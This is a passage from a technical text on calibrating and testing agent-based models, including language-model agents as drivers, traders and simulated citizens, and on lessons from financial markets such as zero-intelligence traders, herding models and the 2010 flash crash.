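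| Round | Users under either rule | Copying rule, first users removed | Independent rule, first users removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 190 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 344 | 0 | 244 |
| 3 | 570 | 0 | 470 |
| 4 | 815 | 0 | 715 |
| 5 | 966 | 0 | 866 |

Records of individual agents would help to choose between these rules, but more data on the totals would not. Under the copying rule, all 90 agents that adopt the tool in round 1 have just looked at a user, whereas under the independent rule only about 9 would have, by chance. The operator could also remove some users in a trial and see whether adoption slows.

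### Calibration by simulated moments

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. One common method compares moments, which are summary numbers such as an average, a variance or the correlation between one period and the next. In the notation of Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, the method looks for the parameters θ that minimise

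(g − ĝ(θ))ᵀ W (g − ĝ(θ))

where g lists the observed moments, ĝ(θ) lists the same moments averaged over simulated runs, and W sets how much each moment counts. Modellers usually give less weight to moments that fluctuate a lot.

In the tool example, suppose 17% of agents use the tool after one round and 46% after three. With equal weights, the comparison for three values of c is as follows:

| Adoption probability c | Simulated users after one round | Simulated users after three rounds | Sum of squared differences |
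|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15.4% | 33.9% | 149 |
| 0.8 | 17.2% | 44.9% | about 1 |
| 1.0 | 19.0% | 57.0% | 125 |

The best value is close to 0.8, and a finer search would locate it more precisely. However, the method returns only one value and does not show how many others fit almost as well.

### Calibration by Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference gives every parameter value a probability. It starts from a prior, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that the model would produce those data with each parameter value. The result is the posterior:

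p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

For most agent-based models, nobody can calculate the likelihood directly. A simple alternative is to draw a value from the prior, run the simulation, keep the value if the output is close to the data, and repeat. In the tool example, an analyst might draw c evenly between 0 and 1 and keep it if the share of users after three rounds is within 2 percentage points of 46%. The kept values would lie mostly between 0.78 and 0.85, so the analyst would discard more than 90% of the runs. The discarded share grows quickly with the number of parameters. According to Dyer and colleagues, older Bayesian methods typically need hundreds of thousands of simulations.

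Researchers have tested two methods that use neural networks to learn from every simulation run. In one, neural posterior estimation, the analyst draws many parameter values, simulates each one, and trains a network to infer a probability distribution over the parameters from the output. The analyst then applies the trained network to the real data.

Neural ratio estimation trains a network to distinguish genuine pairs of parameters and output from pairs with shuffled parameters. If genuine and shuffled pairs are equally common and the network gives a pair a probability d of being genuine, then d/(1 − d) estimates the factor by which seeing the output multiplies the probability of those parameters. For d = 0.8, that factor is 4.

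Dyer and colleagues compared these methods with an older one, kernel density estimation, on a small model of an asset market with four unknown parameters. Unusually, they could calculate the model's likelihood, so they knew the correct posterior. The table gives the distance between each method's posterior and the correct one, where lower is better. Some versions used summary numbers chosen by hand, and others let the network learn its own.

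| Method | Simulations | Distance, first test | Distance, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 150,000 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Neural posterior, summaries chosen by hand | 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Neural posterior, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Neural ratio, summaries chosen by hand | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Neural ratio, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The neural methods were clearly more accurate in the first test, with a fifteenth of the simulations. In the second test, most of their advantage came from learned summaries. Models with dozens of parameters would be a harder test.

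An analyst who doesn't know the correct posterior can still check the method on simulated data. The analyst draws a parameter value, simulates data from it, estimates the posterior from those data, and ranks the true value among samples from that posterior. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If the true value ranks near the top or bottom too often, the method is overconfident. Dyer and colleagues repeated these steps 5,000 times for another market model and found mostly the expected pattern, with a slight bias in one parameter. The check is practical because a trained network needs no new simulations for each data set, whereas the older method could need 100 million in total.

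None of these checks can show that the rules themselves are wrong. Calibrating the copying model would give a narrow range for c even if agents had adopted the tool independently.

### A fast stand-in for the simulator

When a simulation is slow, an analyst can train a statistical model, called an emulator or surrogate, to predict its output from its parameters. Suppose each run takes an hour and a sensitivity analysis needs 10,000 parameter settings. Running them one at a time would take about 14 months. Doing 300 runs to train an emulator would take less than two weeks, and the emulator could then estimate all 10,000 results in seconds. This makes it practical to vary many inputs together and search for combinations that lead to a bad outcome.

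A stand-in is faster than the full simulator but adds no new evidence about the agents, and it can be badly wrong near a tipping point. In the earlier cascade example, a seed of 10% reaches 22% of agents and a seed of 12% reaches everyone. A stand-in that draws a straight line between these results would predict 61% for a seed of 11%, but the correct answer is 30%. It makes sense to rerun the full simulator wherever the stand-in predicts a sharp change, and for any important forecast.

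### A forecasting test on the Austrian economy

Matching past data is a weak test for a model with many adjustable parameters. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) uses a harder test, forecasting data that the model had not used. It simulates the Austrian economy with an agent for each of the country's 8.9 million people and for every firm, in 62 industries.

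The researchers took most parameters directly from official statistics instead of adjusting them until the output looked right. Input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, determine what a firm needs to produce its goods. Each simulated quarter follows a fixed schedule:

1. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation by extrapolating from past values.
2. The program draws random shocks to these expectations and to trade, government spending and the wider euro area.
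3. Firms seek loans and workers.
4. Firms produce, and customers choose sellers at random, with large or cheap firms more likely to attract them.
5. The program updates everyone's accounts.

Poledna and colleagues started the model from each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and late 2019. From each start they ran it 500 times, up to 12 quarters ahead, and used the average as the forecast. They compared its errors with those of standard statistical models, which extrapolate from recent economic data, and those of a model like the ones central banks use. In that model, households and firms plan ahead with a correct understanding of how the economy works. They concluded that the agent-based model could compete with both kinds of model.

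This is an achievement for a method with a poor forecasting record, but the evidence is weaker than 39 independent tests would provide. Forecasts that start one quarter apart and run for three years cover mostly the same events, and only three non-overlapping forecasts fit in the whole period. All the start dates also fall between the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so the test provides little evidence about forecasting sudden breakdowns.

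The result also does not show that the agents' rules were right. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) used the same kind of Austrian data with very different rules, in which firms form, compete and close. It forecast GDP about as well as the earlier model, which needed roughly 183,000 times as many agent steps. The paper attributes this accuracy to the input–output tables, but that may overstate their role, because the statistical models in Poledna and colleagues' test forecast competitively without them.

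*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) describes a successor to the Austrian model that covers 38 countries. It reached lower errors with more realistic rules, more detailed data and neural Bayesian calibration. Because all three changed together, it is unclear how much the rules contributed to the improvement. In the paper's example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but neither agent-based model nor a simple extrapolation predicted investment well.

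Having the right rules matters more when a model is used to explain events than when it is used to forecast them. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), researchers used the Poledna model to attribute Canada's post-pandemic inflation first to input costs, then to expectations, and finally to demand from other firms. A model with different rules might forecast the same inflation rate but attribute it differently.

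### Putting the deployed model in the simulation

Modellers have to guess how people make decisions, but they can simulate AI agents by running the same language model, with the same instructions and tools, as the real agents use. This removes much of the doubt about the agents' decision rules. Modellers still have to choose when the agents act, whom they interact with, which documents they read and how any people they deal with behave.

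The main drawback is that every decision takes at least one query to the model. In the ring-road study described below, 22 drivers deciding twice a second needed 13,200 queries for five simulated minutes, which took an estimated 10 to 15 hours. Poledna and colleagues ran their own simulation 500 times from each start date. Running the ring-road simulation that many times would take 6.6 million queries.

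The results also apply only to the model version tested. In the majority game, for example, critical population sizes measured on older models did not hold for newer ones. After an update, an operator can send the old and new versions the same sample of prompts and rerun the simulation if their answers differ. The operator needs about 400 answers from each version to reliably detect a change from 50% to 60% in how often an agent takes an action.

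### One query for many agents

If many agents are alike, the modeller can query one representative of each type. Chopra and colleagues call these types archetypes. They ask the language model the same question several times for each archetype, estimate the probability of each answer, and draw a separate random decision for every agent in it, so agents of the same type can still act differently.

A simulation of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic used this method. It used GPT-3.5 to choose whether people would isolate at home and whether they would work, based on details such as age, income, local case numbers and government payments. About 400 queries were enough to generate weekly work decisions for each of 8.4 million simulated people. The resulting changes in employment correlated positively with official data in three of the city's five boroughs.

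Chopra and colleagues then compared three ways to allocate 300 queries per step. After calibrating each model to past data, they forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Type of agent | People simulated | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
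| One query per person | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The poor result for 300 individually simulated people suggests that simulating the whole population matters more than querying the model separately for each person. The language model's contribution is less clear. The fixed rules did not let people isolate in response to rising cases, and a simple rule allowing this might have closed much of the gap. GPT-3.5 may also have learned about the pandemic's later course in training, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

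Archetypes leave out lasting differences between agents of the same type. Suppose half of a group take an action every week and the other half never do. An archetype gives every agent a probability of 0.5, which correctly predicts that half the group will act in any week. But after four weeks it predicts that 94% will have acted at least once, when the true figure is still 50%. If the action were visiting an infected site, the simulation would overstate how many agents were exposed.

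The method can also understate how much agents move together, because sampling each decision separately leaves out any shared cause that the prompt does not mention. With three queries per archetype, the standard error of the estimated probability can be as high as 0.29. Every agent of that archetype shares the error, so simulating a million of them doesn't average it out.

An archetype can sometimes represent AI agents exactly, because copies of one model that receive identical prompts have the same probability of giving each answer, which is not true of two people of the same age and income. The archetype becomes approximate once the agents' memories differ. Even the simple naming game had 1,365 possible memories, and agents with long written histories might each need their own archetype.

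### Language-model drivers on a ring road

Traffic experiments show the value of using the real agents and how hard it is to explain what they do. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre ring at about 30 km/h. Although nothing blocked the road, stop-and-go waves formed and travelled backwards through the traffic. A later field experiment, *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), reproduced such waves with 21 or 22 cars and damped them by controlling one car.

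In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated the 2008 set-up with 22 drivers run by GLM-4-Flash, a language model from Zhipu AI. Every half second, each driver read its speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed and the last five seconds of history, then chose how much to speed up or slow down. Qi and Guan prompted the drivers to drive steadily and never collide, and a separate safety program could override a dangerous choice.

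The drivers produced stop-and-go waves and averaged 5.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.12. Cars following a standard fixed rule averaged 7.8 metres per second, with almost no variation. Qi and Guan then tried to reproduce the variation in other ways.

| Drivers | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 2.12 |
| Language model with temperature cut from 0.6 to 0.1 | 1.97 |
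| Fixed rule | below 0.001 |
| Fixed rule with random noise | 0.16 |
| Fixed rule with noise that lasts about half a second | 0.37 |
| Fixed rule with different parameters for each car | below 0.001 |
| Fixed rule with a half-second delay | below 0.001 |
| Another fixed rule, worst run | 0.04 |

Random noise had little effect because the fixed rule corrects each disturbance before it can grow. Speed variation rose only in proportion to the noise, so matching the language model's variation would have required random accelerations of about 12 metres per second squared, four times the cars' maximum. Fixed differences between drivers also failed to reproduce this variation. A cautious driver keeps a longer gap, but once the gaps have settled, every car on a single-lane ring must travel at the same speed.

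The language-model drivers kept creating new differences between cars. Ten seconds into one run, two cars were slowly closing on the cars ahead of them, with gaps of 5.0 and 5.5 metres. One driver chose to speed up by 0.5 metres per second and the other to slow down by 0.1. Qi and Guan propose that such choices gradually shorten some gaps until a car has to brake hard, which starts a wave. None of the 22 cars leaned consistently towards speeding up or slowing down across five runs, so the drivers did not have fixed driving styles.

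These comparisons do not establish that the language model causes a new kind of instability. The fixed-rule cars differed from the language-model cars both in their average reactions and in the program that turned decisions into acceleration. If the language model's average reaction is too strong or too late, even a tiny disturbance could grow into a wave. Lowering the temperature made the choices less random but hardly changed the result, which suggests that the average reaction is responsible. A direct test would be to fit a fixed rule to the average of the logged decisions and run it through the same safety program.

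Fixed rules can produce stop-and-go waves with other settings. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) generated them on a ring with a standard driver model, and in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) they persisted once the simulated ring held at least 27 cars. A match between the waves of language-model drivers and those of human drivers is therefore weak evidence that the two make decisions in the same way.

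### From 22 cars to 44

Qi and Guan also mixed the two kinds of driver to find how many language-model drivers it takes to cause congestion. Of the 22-car runs, 3 of 10 became congested with 4 language-model drivers, 6 of 11 with 5, and all 10 with 6. The estimated tipping point was 5 language-model drivers, or 23% of the cars. It rose to 50% with 18 cars on the same ring and 79% with 14, while runs with 10 cars never became congested.

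The tipping point did not hold on a larger ring with the same density. At a share of 27%, all ten runs with 22 cars became congested, but none of the three runs with 44 cars on 460 metres did. Qi and Guan suggest that a wave on the longer ring passes more fixed-rule cars, which weaken it before it returns to its starting point. Both sets of simulations also lasted five minutes, so waves had time for only half as many circuits of the longer ring. Either way, 23% is partly a finite-size effect of the 22-car ring and not a safe limit for a real road.

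The study used one language model, one Chinese prompt and a single lane without overtaking, and the drivers could not communicate. The safety program strongly affected the outcome. In a single run with most of it removed, the standard deviation of speed rose from 2.11 to 3.00 and the log recorded 7,848 collisions instead of none. An operator could reuse the method for warehouse robots or drones, but would have to measure the tipping point again with the actual model, safety program and number of machines.

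## What financial markets show about populations of traders

Financial exchanges keep better records than almost any other place where programs interact. They log trades with the time, price and account, so researchers can compare predictions with what thousands of real traders did. Research on markets supports three ideas that matter for populations of AI agents. Researchers can predict some outcomes better from the trading rules than from the traders' intentions. Adding traders can calm a market or leave it as turbulent as before, depending on how they influence one another. A few accounts can affect a market more than thousands of others.

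### Random traders in a double auction

Most exchanges use a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which each buyer knew only the most they should pay for a unit, and each seller knew only their own cost. Within a few rounds, prices came close to the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Economists usually attributed this to the traders' efforts to make money.

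Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested that explanation with programs that make no such effort. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the idea came from a university course where students wrote trading programs and wanted one by their teachers to compete against. Gode and Sunder wrote theirs in a single line of code. A seller asks a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and the unit's value to it. These zero-intelligence traders have no memory and learn nothing. A budget limit, their only restriction, stops them from offering a price at which they would lose money.

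Gode and Sunder compared markets by allocative efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that in markets of 12 traders, business students and random traders with the budget limit both reached about 99%. Random traders without the limit reached about 90%. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a programming error that would explain the result but found none.

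A market can lose efficiency in three ways: traders accept a loss, a profitable trade never happens, or a high-cost seller or low-value buyer displaces a trader who would have gained more. The budget limit prevents losses, and repeated chances to bid make missed trades rare. Probability limits the harm from the wrong trader getting the deal. Suppose a buyer values a unit at 200 and takes the lower of two random asks. One seller has a cost of 40, so the highest possible joint profit is 160. The table shows the results for different costs of the other seller.

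| Cost of the other seller | Chance that it asks less | Joint profit lost if it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 44% | 20 | 8.75 |
| 120 | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| 180 | 6% | 140 | 8.75 |

A seller whose sale would waste a lot of profit rarely sells, because it can ask only high prices. The average loss never exceeds 20, or 12.5% of the best possible profit. In a similar model with an unlimited number of unsuitable buyers and sellers, Sunder reports a minimum efficiency of about 80%.

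Random traders are also a useful baseline for explaining behaviour. In experiments with people, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price affected trading, although in theory it should not. Researchers had attributed this to traders changing their strategies. As Ladley describes, Gode and Sunder later reproduced five of seven such effects with random traders, which have no strategy to change. Similarly, if AI agents seem to be coordinating, an analyst can run random agents under the same rules and check whether the pattern remains.

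### Efficient trades at the wrong price

A market can be highly efficient even when its prices are far from equilibrium. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images. They could predict the size of the gap from probabilities alone, and concluded that Gode and Sunder's results were partly due to their choice of markets.

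For example, suppose ten sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 100, and five buyers each value a unit at 150. Competition among the surplus sellers should push the price down to 100. But if sellers ask random prices of at least 100 and buyers bid random prices up to 150, they trade at prices throughout the range from 100 to 150, and the average stays well above 100. Given enough time, all five buyers still get a unit, so the market is 100% efficient. The trading rules are enough to predict the total gain in this case, but not how buyers and sellers divide it.

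Cliff and Bruten then gave the random traders a simple form of learning. Prices in markets of these "zero-intelligence-plus" traders were much closer to prices in human markets.

Small details of the trading rules can also affect the results. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces Gode and Sunder's findings and reports that they depend crucially on a detail of the protocol that earlier researchers had overlooked. Ladley also cites a study in which efficiency dropped when random traders took part in several linked markets. A test with random agents should therefore use the exact rules of the system being predicted.

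### Predicting the spread from the flow of orders

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, extended the study of random traders from classroom markets to the London Stock Exchange. Impatient traders there send market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Patient traders send limit orders, which name a worst acceptable price and may have to wait. The spread, the gap between the lowest waiting ask and the highest waiting bid, is a cost for anyone who needs to trade at once.

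The model treats all orders as random and needs four measurements:

- μ, the number of shares in market orders that arrive per minute;
- α, the number of shares in limit orders that arrive per minute for each unit of price;
- δ, the rate at which traders cancel waiting orders; and
- σ, the size of a typical order.

Market orders use up the waiting orders and limit orders replace them. Dividing μ by α leaves a quantity measured in units of price, which sets the scale of the spread. The ratio ε = σδ/μ compares how fast cancellations and trades remove waiting orders. A mean-field analysis of the model then gives the average spread:

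spread = (μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4))

Suppose market orders arrive at 200 shares per minute, and limit orders at 100 shares per minute for each hundredth of a per cent of the price. If the typical order is 100 shares and traders cancel a fifth of waiting orders per minute, then ε = 0.1 and the predicted spread is 2 × 0.61 = 1.2 hundredths of a per cent. Doubling the flow of market orders would raise the predicted spread to 1.9 hundredths, whereas doubling the flow of limit orders instead would reduce it to 0.6.

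Farmer and colleagues tested the formula on 11 stocks, using about six million orders and cancellations from August 1998 to April 2000. They put each stock's average rates into the formula and compared the predicted spread with the actual one. The predictions explained 96% of the variation in spreads between stocks. On a logarithmic plot, the slope was 0.99 ± 0.10, where 1 would be perfect. A second formula, for how quickly prices wander, explained 76% of the variation.

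The researchers derived both formulas before they looked at the data, which makes the fit more convincing. Their one free choice was the range of prices within which they counted orders. Real traders place most orders near the best prices, whereas the model assumes orders are spread evenly.

Both formulas link order rates, which the analyst has to measure, to prices in the same period, so neither forecasts tomorrow's market. Farmer and colleagues consider explaining why the rates change to be the harder problem. The model also cannot determine whether a share should cost £1 or £10, and its prices reverse direction more often than real ones do. It assumes that traders send orders at the same rate whatever happens to the price, which is least likely to be true in a crash. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) describes later "low-intelligence" models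 that use more realistic patterns for placing and cancelling orders.

An operator could try the same approach on a system in which AI agents post, accept and withdraw tasks. Measuring those three rates might be enough to predict how long a task waits, even if nobody can predict which agent will accept it.

### Kirman's ants

The random traders above ignore one another, but real traders often copy each other. *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* (2013) describes how entomologists gave an ant colony two identical food sources. Most of the ants used only one source at any given time, and after a while the majority switched to the other. In *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993), the economist Alan Kirman modelled this behaviour and proposed that the same process could explain herding in financial markets, with traders switching between two views instead of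 two food sources.

In the model, each of N agents is in one of two states. If n agents are in the other state, an agent switches at the rate

a + bn

Here a is the rate at which an agent switches on its own, and b measures how strongly each agent in the other state attracts it. For a large population, the probability of finding a share x of the agents in the first state is proportional to

[x(1 − x)]^(a/b − 1)

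If a is larger than b, the exponent is positive and an even split is the most likely state. If a is smaller than b, the exponent is negative and the curve has two peaks, at 0 and 1. The population is then almost unanimous most of the time and occasionally changes sides, without any news or other outside cause. If a equals b, all splits are equally likely.

The mean-field equation does not capture these swings. Copying moves agents in both directions equally often on average, so its effects cancel, leaving dx/dt = a(1 − 2x). This equation predicts that the population settles at an even split, but when the distribution of x has two peaks, the population spends very little time near that split.

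Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's Ants*, found that in the two-peaked case, the time the population takes to change sides depends only on a and not on b. To predict how often such a group will change sides, an operator would therefore need to measure how often its members switch without influence from others.

### When more agents bring calm

According to *Signal amplification in an agent-based herding model* (2013), Kirman's 1993 paper made influence depend on the fraction of agents in the other state instead of the number. This divides b by the population size N, so the switching rate becomes a + bn/N and the exponent becomes aN/b − 1. With a/b = 0.01, the exponent is negative below 100 agents, zero at 100 and positive above, so the two peaks disappear in any population of more than 100.

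The table shows how much of the time at least 90% of the agents are on the same side, for a/b = 0.01.

| Agents | Influence depends on the number of others | Influence depends on the fraction of others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 85% |
| 100 | 98% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 98% | less than 0.01% |

The difference comes from how often agents copy. Each switch changes the share of agents on each side by 1/N. If influence depends on numbers, each of N agents responds to up to N others, so copying causes switches at a rate proportional to N². This adds variance per unit time in proportion to N² × (1/N)², which does not shrink as the population grows. If influence depends on fractions, the rate is proportional to N, and the added variance falls as 1/N. Independent switching pulls the population back towards an even split equally strongly in both cases.

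Economists call this sensitivity to population size N-dependence. *System size and network effects in a probabilistic herding model* (Alfarano and Milaković) describes how the distribution becomes an ever narrower bell curve as agents are added. The effect also appears in models other than Kirman's. Egenter, Lux and Stauffer reported in 1999 that simulated stock markets behaved differently depending on the number of traders. A model that produces realistic bubbles with 100 traders may therefore produce almost none with 10,000, even under the same rules.

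Several later economists made influence depend on the number of traders, so the fluctuations persist at any population size. This makes the model look more like a real market, but it is not evidence that traders influence one another this way. An analyst has to find out how influence works in the population being studied.

Alfarano and Milaković (2007), in *Should Network Structure Matter in Agent-Based Finance?*, found that the network of contacts, which determines who can influence whom, had a crucial effect on the model's overall results, while differences in behaviour between agents had little effect. *Continuous transition from the extensive to the non-extensive statistics* (2014) reports that the important feature of the network is how the average number of contacts grows with the population, and that the network's detailed layout does not matter for this model.

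A rough calculation shows why. If each agent has d contacts and responds to the number of them in the other state, it sees on average dn/N such contacts. The effective influence is then bd/N, and the two peaks survive as long as

N < d × b/a

With a/b = 0.01 and ten contacts per agent, the limit is about 1,000 agents. If every agent is in contact with all the others, d grows with N and the peaks never disappear.

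The speed of communication has a similar effect. *Switching Rates and the Asymptotic Behavior of Herding Models* traces the dependence on population size (N) to both the network and how fast information travels through it. It matters whether an agent's input grows with the population, as in the comparison of the naming game with the majority game. For example, the swings can persist in a large population if every agent reads the whole of a shared message board.

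Even a large population can remain turbulent if a tightly connected group is at its centre. In herding models, fluctuations often fade as the number of agents grows, a problem called N-dependence. Alfarano, Milaković and Raddant, in *Hierarchical networks effects in a financial herding model*, avoided it by dividing the agents into two groups, one of them a fully connected core that herds as in Kirman's model. An analyst who judged such a market by its total number of agents would expect it to be much calmer than it is.

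### Fifteen thousand accounts in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied it using confidential records that linked every trade to an account. They focused on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000, and the E-mini traded only on a single electronic exchange.

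The paper quotes US regulators' account of the events. At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster whenever other traders became more active. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had fallen below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to where they started.

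Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts by what they did, because traders in this market had no official roles. They first looked for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An intermediary had to meet three conditions on the three days before the crash:

1. It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days.
2. Its position at the end of the day averaged at most 5% of the volume it had traded.
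3. During the day, its position typically differed from the closing one by at most 0.5% of that volume.

The researchers classed the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders and the other intermediaries as market makers. They classed the remaining accounts separately on each day. The figures for 3–5 May are daily averages.

| Class | Rule | Accounts, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Accounts, 6 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
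|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 most active intermediaries | 15 | 34.2% | 16 | 28.6% |
| Market makers | Other intermediaries | 189 | 10.5% | 179 | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Ended the day having bought at least 15% of their volume, net | 1,013 | 11.9% | 1,263 | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Ended the day having sold at least 15% of their volume, net | 1,088 | 12.1% | 1,276 | 10.0% |
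| Opportunistic traders | All others trading 10 contracts or more | 3,504 | 30.8% | 5,808 | 40.1% |
| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts | 6,065 | 0.5% | 6,880 | 0.3% |

Before the crash, the average high-frequency account traded more than four times as much as all 6,065 small traders combined. A model in which every account is typical of the population would not capture this difference.

### What the 16 accounts did

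The high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but they could not absorb the selling. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The combined position of all intermediaries stayed below 6,000 contracts on all four days, less than a twelfth of the planned sale. Both groups bought at first as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell significantly further.

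Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's position with price changes, second by second. High-frequency traders normally bought about 31 contracts for each step (tick) that the price rose. This relation did not change significantly during the crash, but it did while prices were recovering. Market makers normally sold about 15 contracts for each tick the price rose and bought as it fell, but this relation nearly disappeared during the crash.

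The evidence that they did not change during the fall is weaker than it may seem. The regression explains only about 2% of the second-by-second changes in their position, and the fall lasted less than 14 minutes. Based on the published estimates, their response to price could have weakened or strengthened by about 40% without the test detecting it.

The most active accounts were also faster. On 3–5 May, high-frequency traders made 34% of purchases that accepted a waiting sell offer. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before the ask price rose and 15% for the first 100 at the new price. The researchers consider this consistent with high-frequency traders trading against other traders' orders just before those orders become out of date.

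### Forecasts and explanations after the event

Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts as intermediaries by their behaviour on earlier days, and the limits on those accounts' holdings hardly changed on the day of the crash. On the morning of 6 May, a forecaster with the same records could therefore have predicted that intermediaries would hold a few thousand contracts at most, and that a much larger sale would need other buyers, probably at lower prices.

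The other classes are useful only for explaining what happened. An account was classed as a fundamental seller on 6 May if it had sold a lot by the end of that day, so nobody could have used the label as a warning that morning. During the fall, these sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than the fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, probably because they could sell shares elsewhere at the same time. The table shows how many opportunistic traders there were and how much they traded, but not how much they would be willing to buy in an emergency.

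The classes also would not have revealed that one company was about to make the largest change in position by any trader that year. The records give good evidence about how a market responds to a large order, but little about when one will arrive. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the cut-offs of 5%, 0.5% and 15% are specific to this market, and one crash cannot show how well the same classes would predict another.

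For a population of AI agents, the equivalent would be to measure how much work or risk each active agent normally takes on, and the level at which it normally stops taking on more. An operator could then estimate how large a shock the population can absorb, even without knowing what might cause one.

### Language-model traders in Smith's auction

Recent experiments test how far the results about trading rules apply to language models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so the equilibrium was six trades per round at $2.00. At each turn, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the best bid and ask and the history of offers, and let it post a price. Each of the ten runs had five rounds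 of up to 300 turns.

The table compares the first and last rounds. Price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from equilibrium, as a percentage of the equilibrium price.

| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 4.1 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 3.5 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
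| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 6.2 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | not reported | not reported | 6 | 11.8 | 3.5 |

None of the markets fully reached equilibrium, and all three were less efficient than Gode and Sunder's markets of random traders. The smallest model did best, although Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

The low efficiency was mainly due to missed trades. Agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent, which protected their profit but used up turns. Closing a 50-cent gap one cent at a time for each of six trades would take all 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost closed, while Gemini agents accepted gaps of about 50 cents. Random traders don't have this problem because they often make a generous offer by accident.

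We can therefore predict high efficiency from the double auction's rules only if traders are willing to close a deal in the time available. The comparison with Gode and Sunder is inexact because the two studies used different time limits and other rules. Running random traders in Struski and colleagues' market would show how much the 300-turn limit alone reduces efficiency.

Measuring one trading behaviour may be enough to improve the forecast. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated markets that mixed random traders with traders built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Prices stayed closer to fair value as the share of language-model traders rose. How aggressively each model traded on a wrong price was enough to explain the models' ranking. This supports the low-intelligence approach of starting with the market's rules and adding only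 the behaviour that affects the result.

### More agents, same headline

Adding language-model traders can also make a market less stable. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), agents in a simulated market sold in response to a headline. In one setting, 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, and 400 agents crashed it in all 5 runs. Simulations using the agents' measured policy gave the same counts. It took more agents to crash deeper markets, which have more waiting orders.

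This mechanism differs from Kirman's because the agents need not copy one another. If they all react to the same headline in the same way, their total sales grow in proportion to their number, while the waiting buy orders stay the same. The effect therefore depends on how many agents share a model and a source of news, relative to how much selling the market can absorb. According to the paper, 1,500 agents would be about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

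Spreading out the sales made crashes less common with 200 agents, but larger populations still crashed the market. When each of the 200 agents split its sale into two orders, the market crashed in 13% to 17% of runs, compared with 87% to 93% with a single order. It never crashed when they split their sales into four orders.

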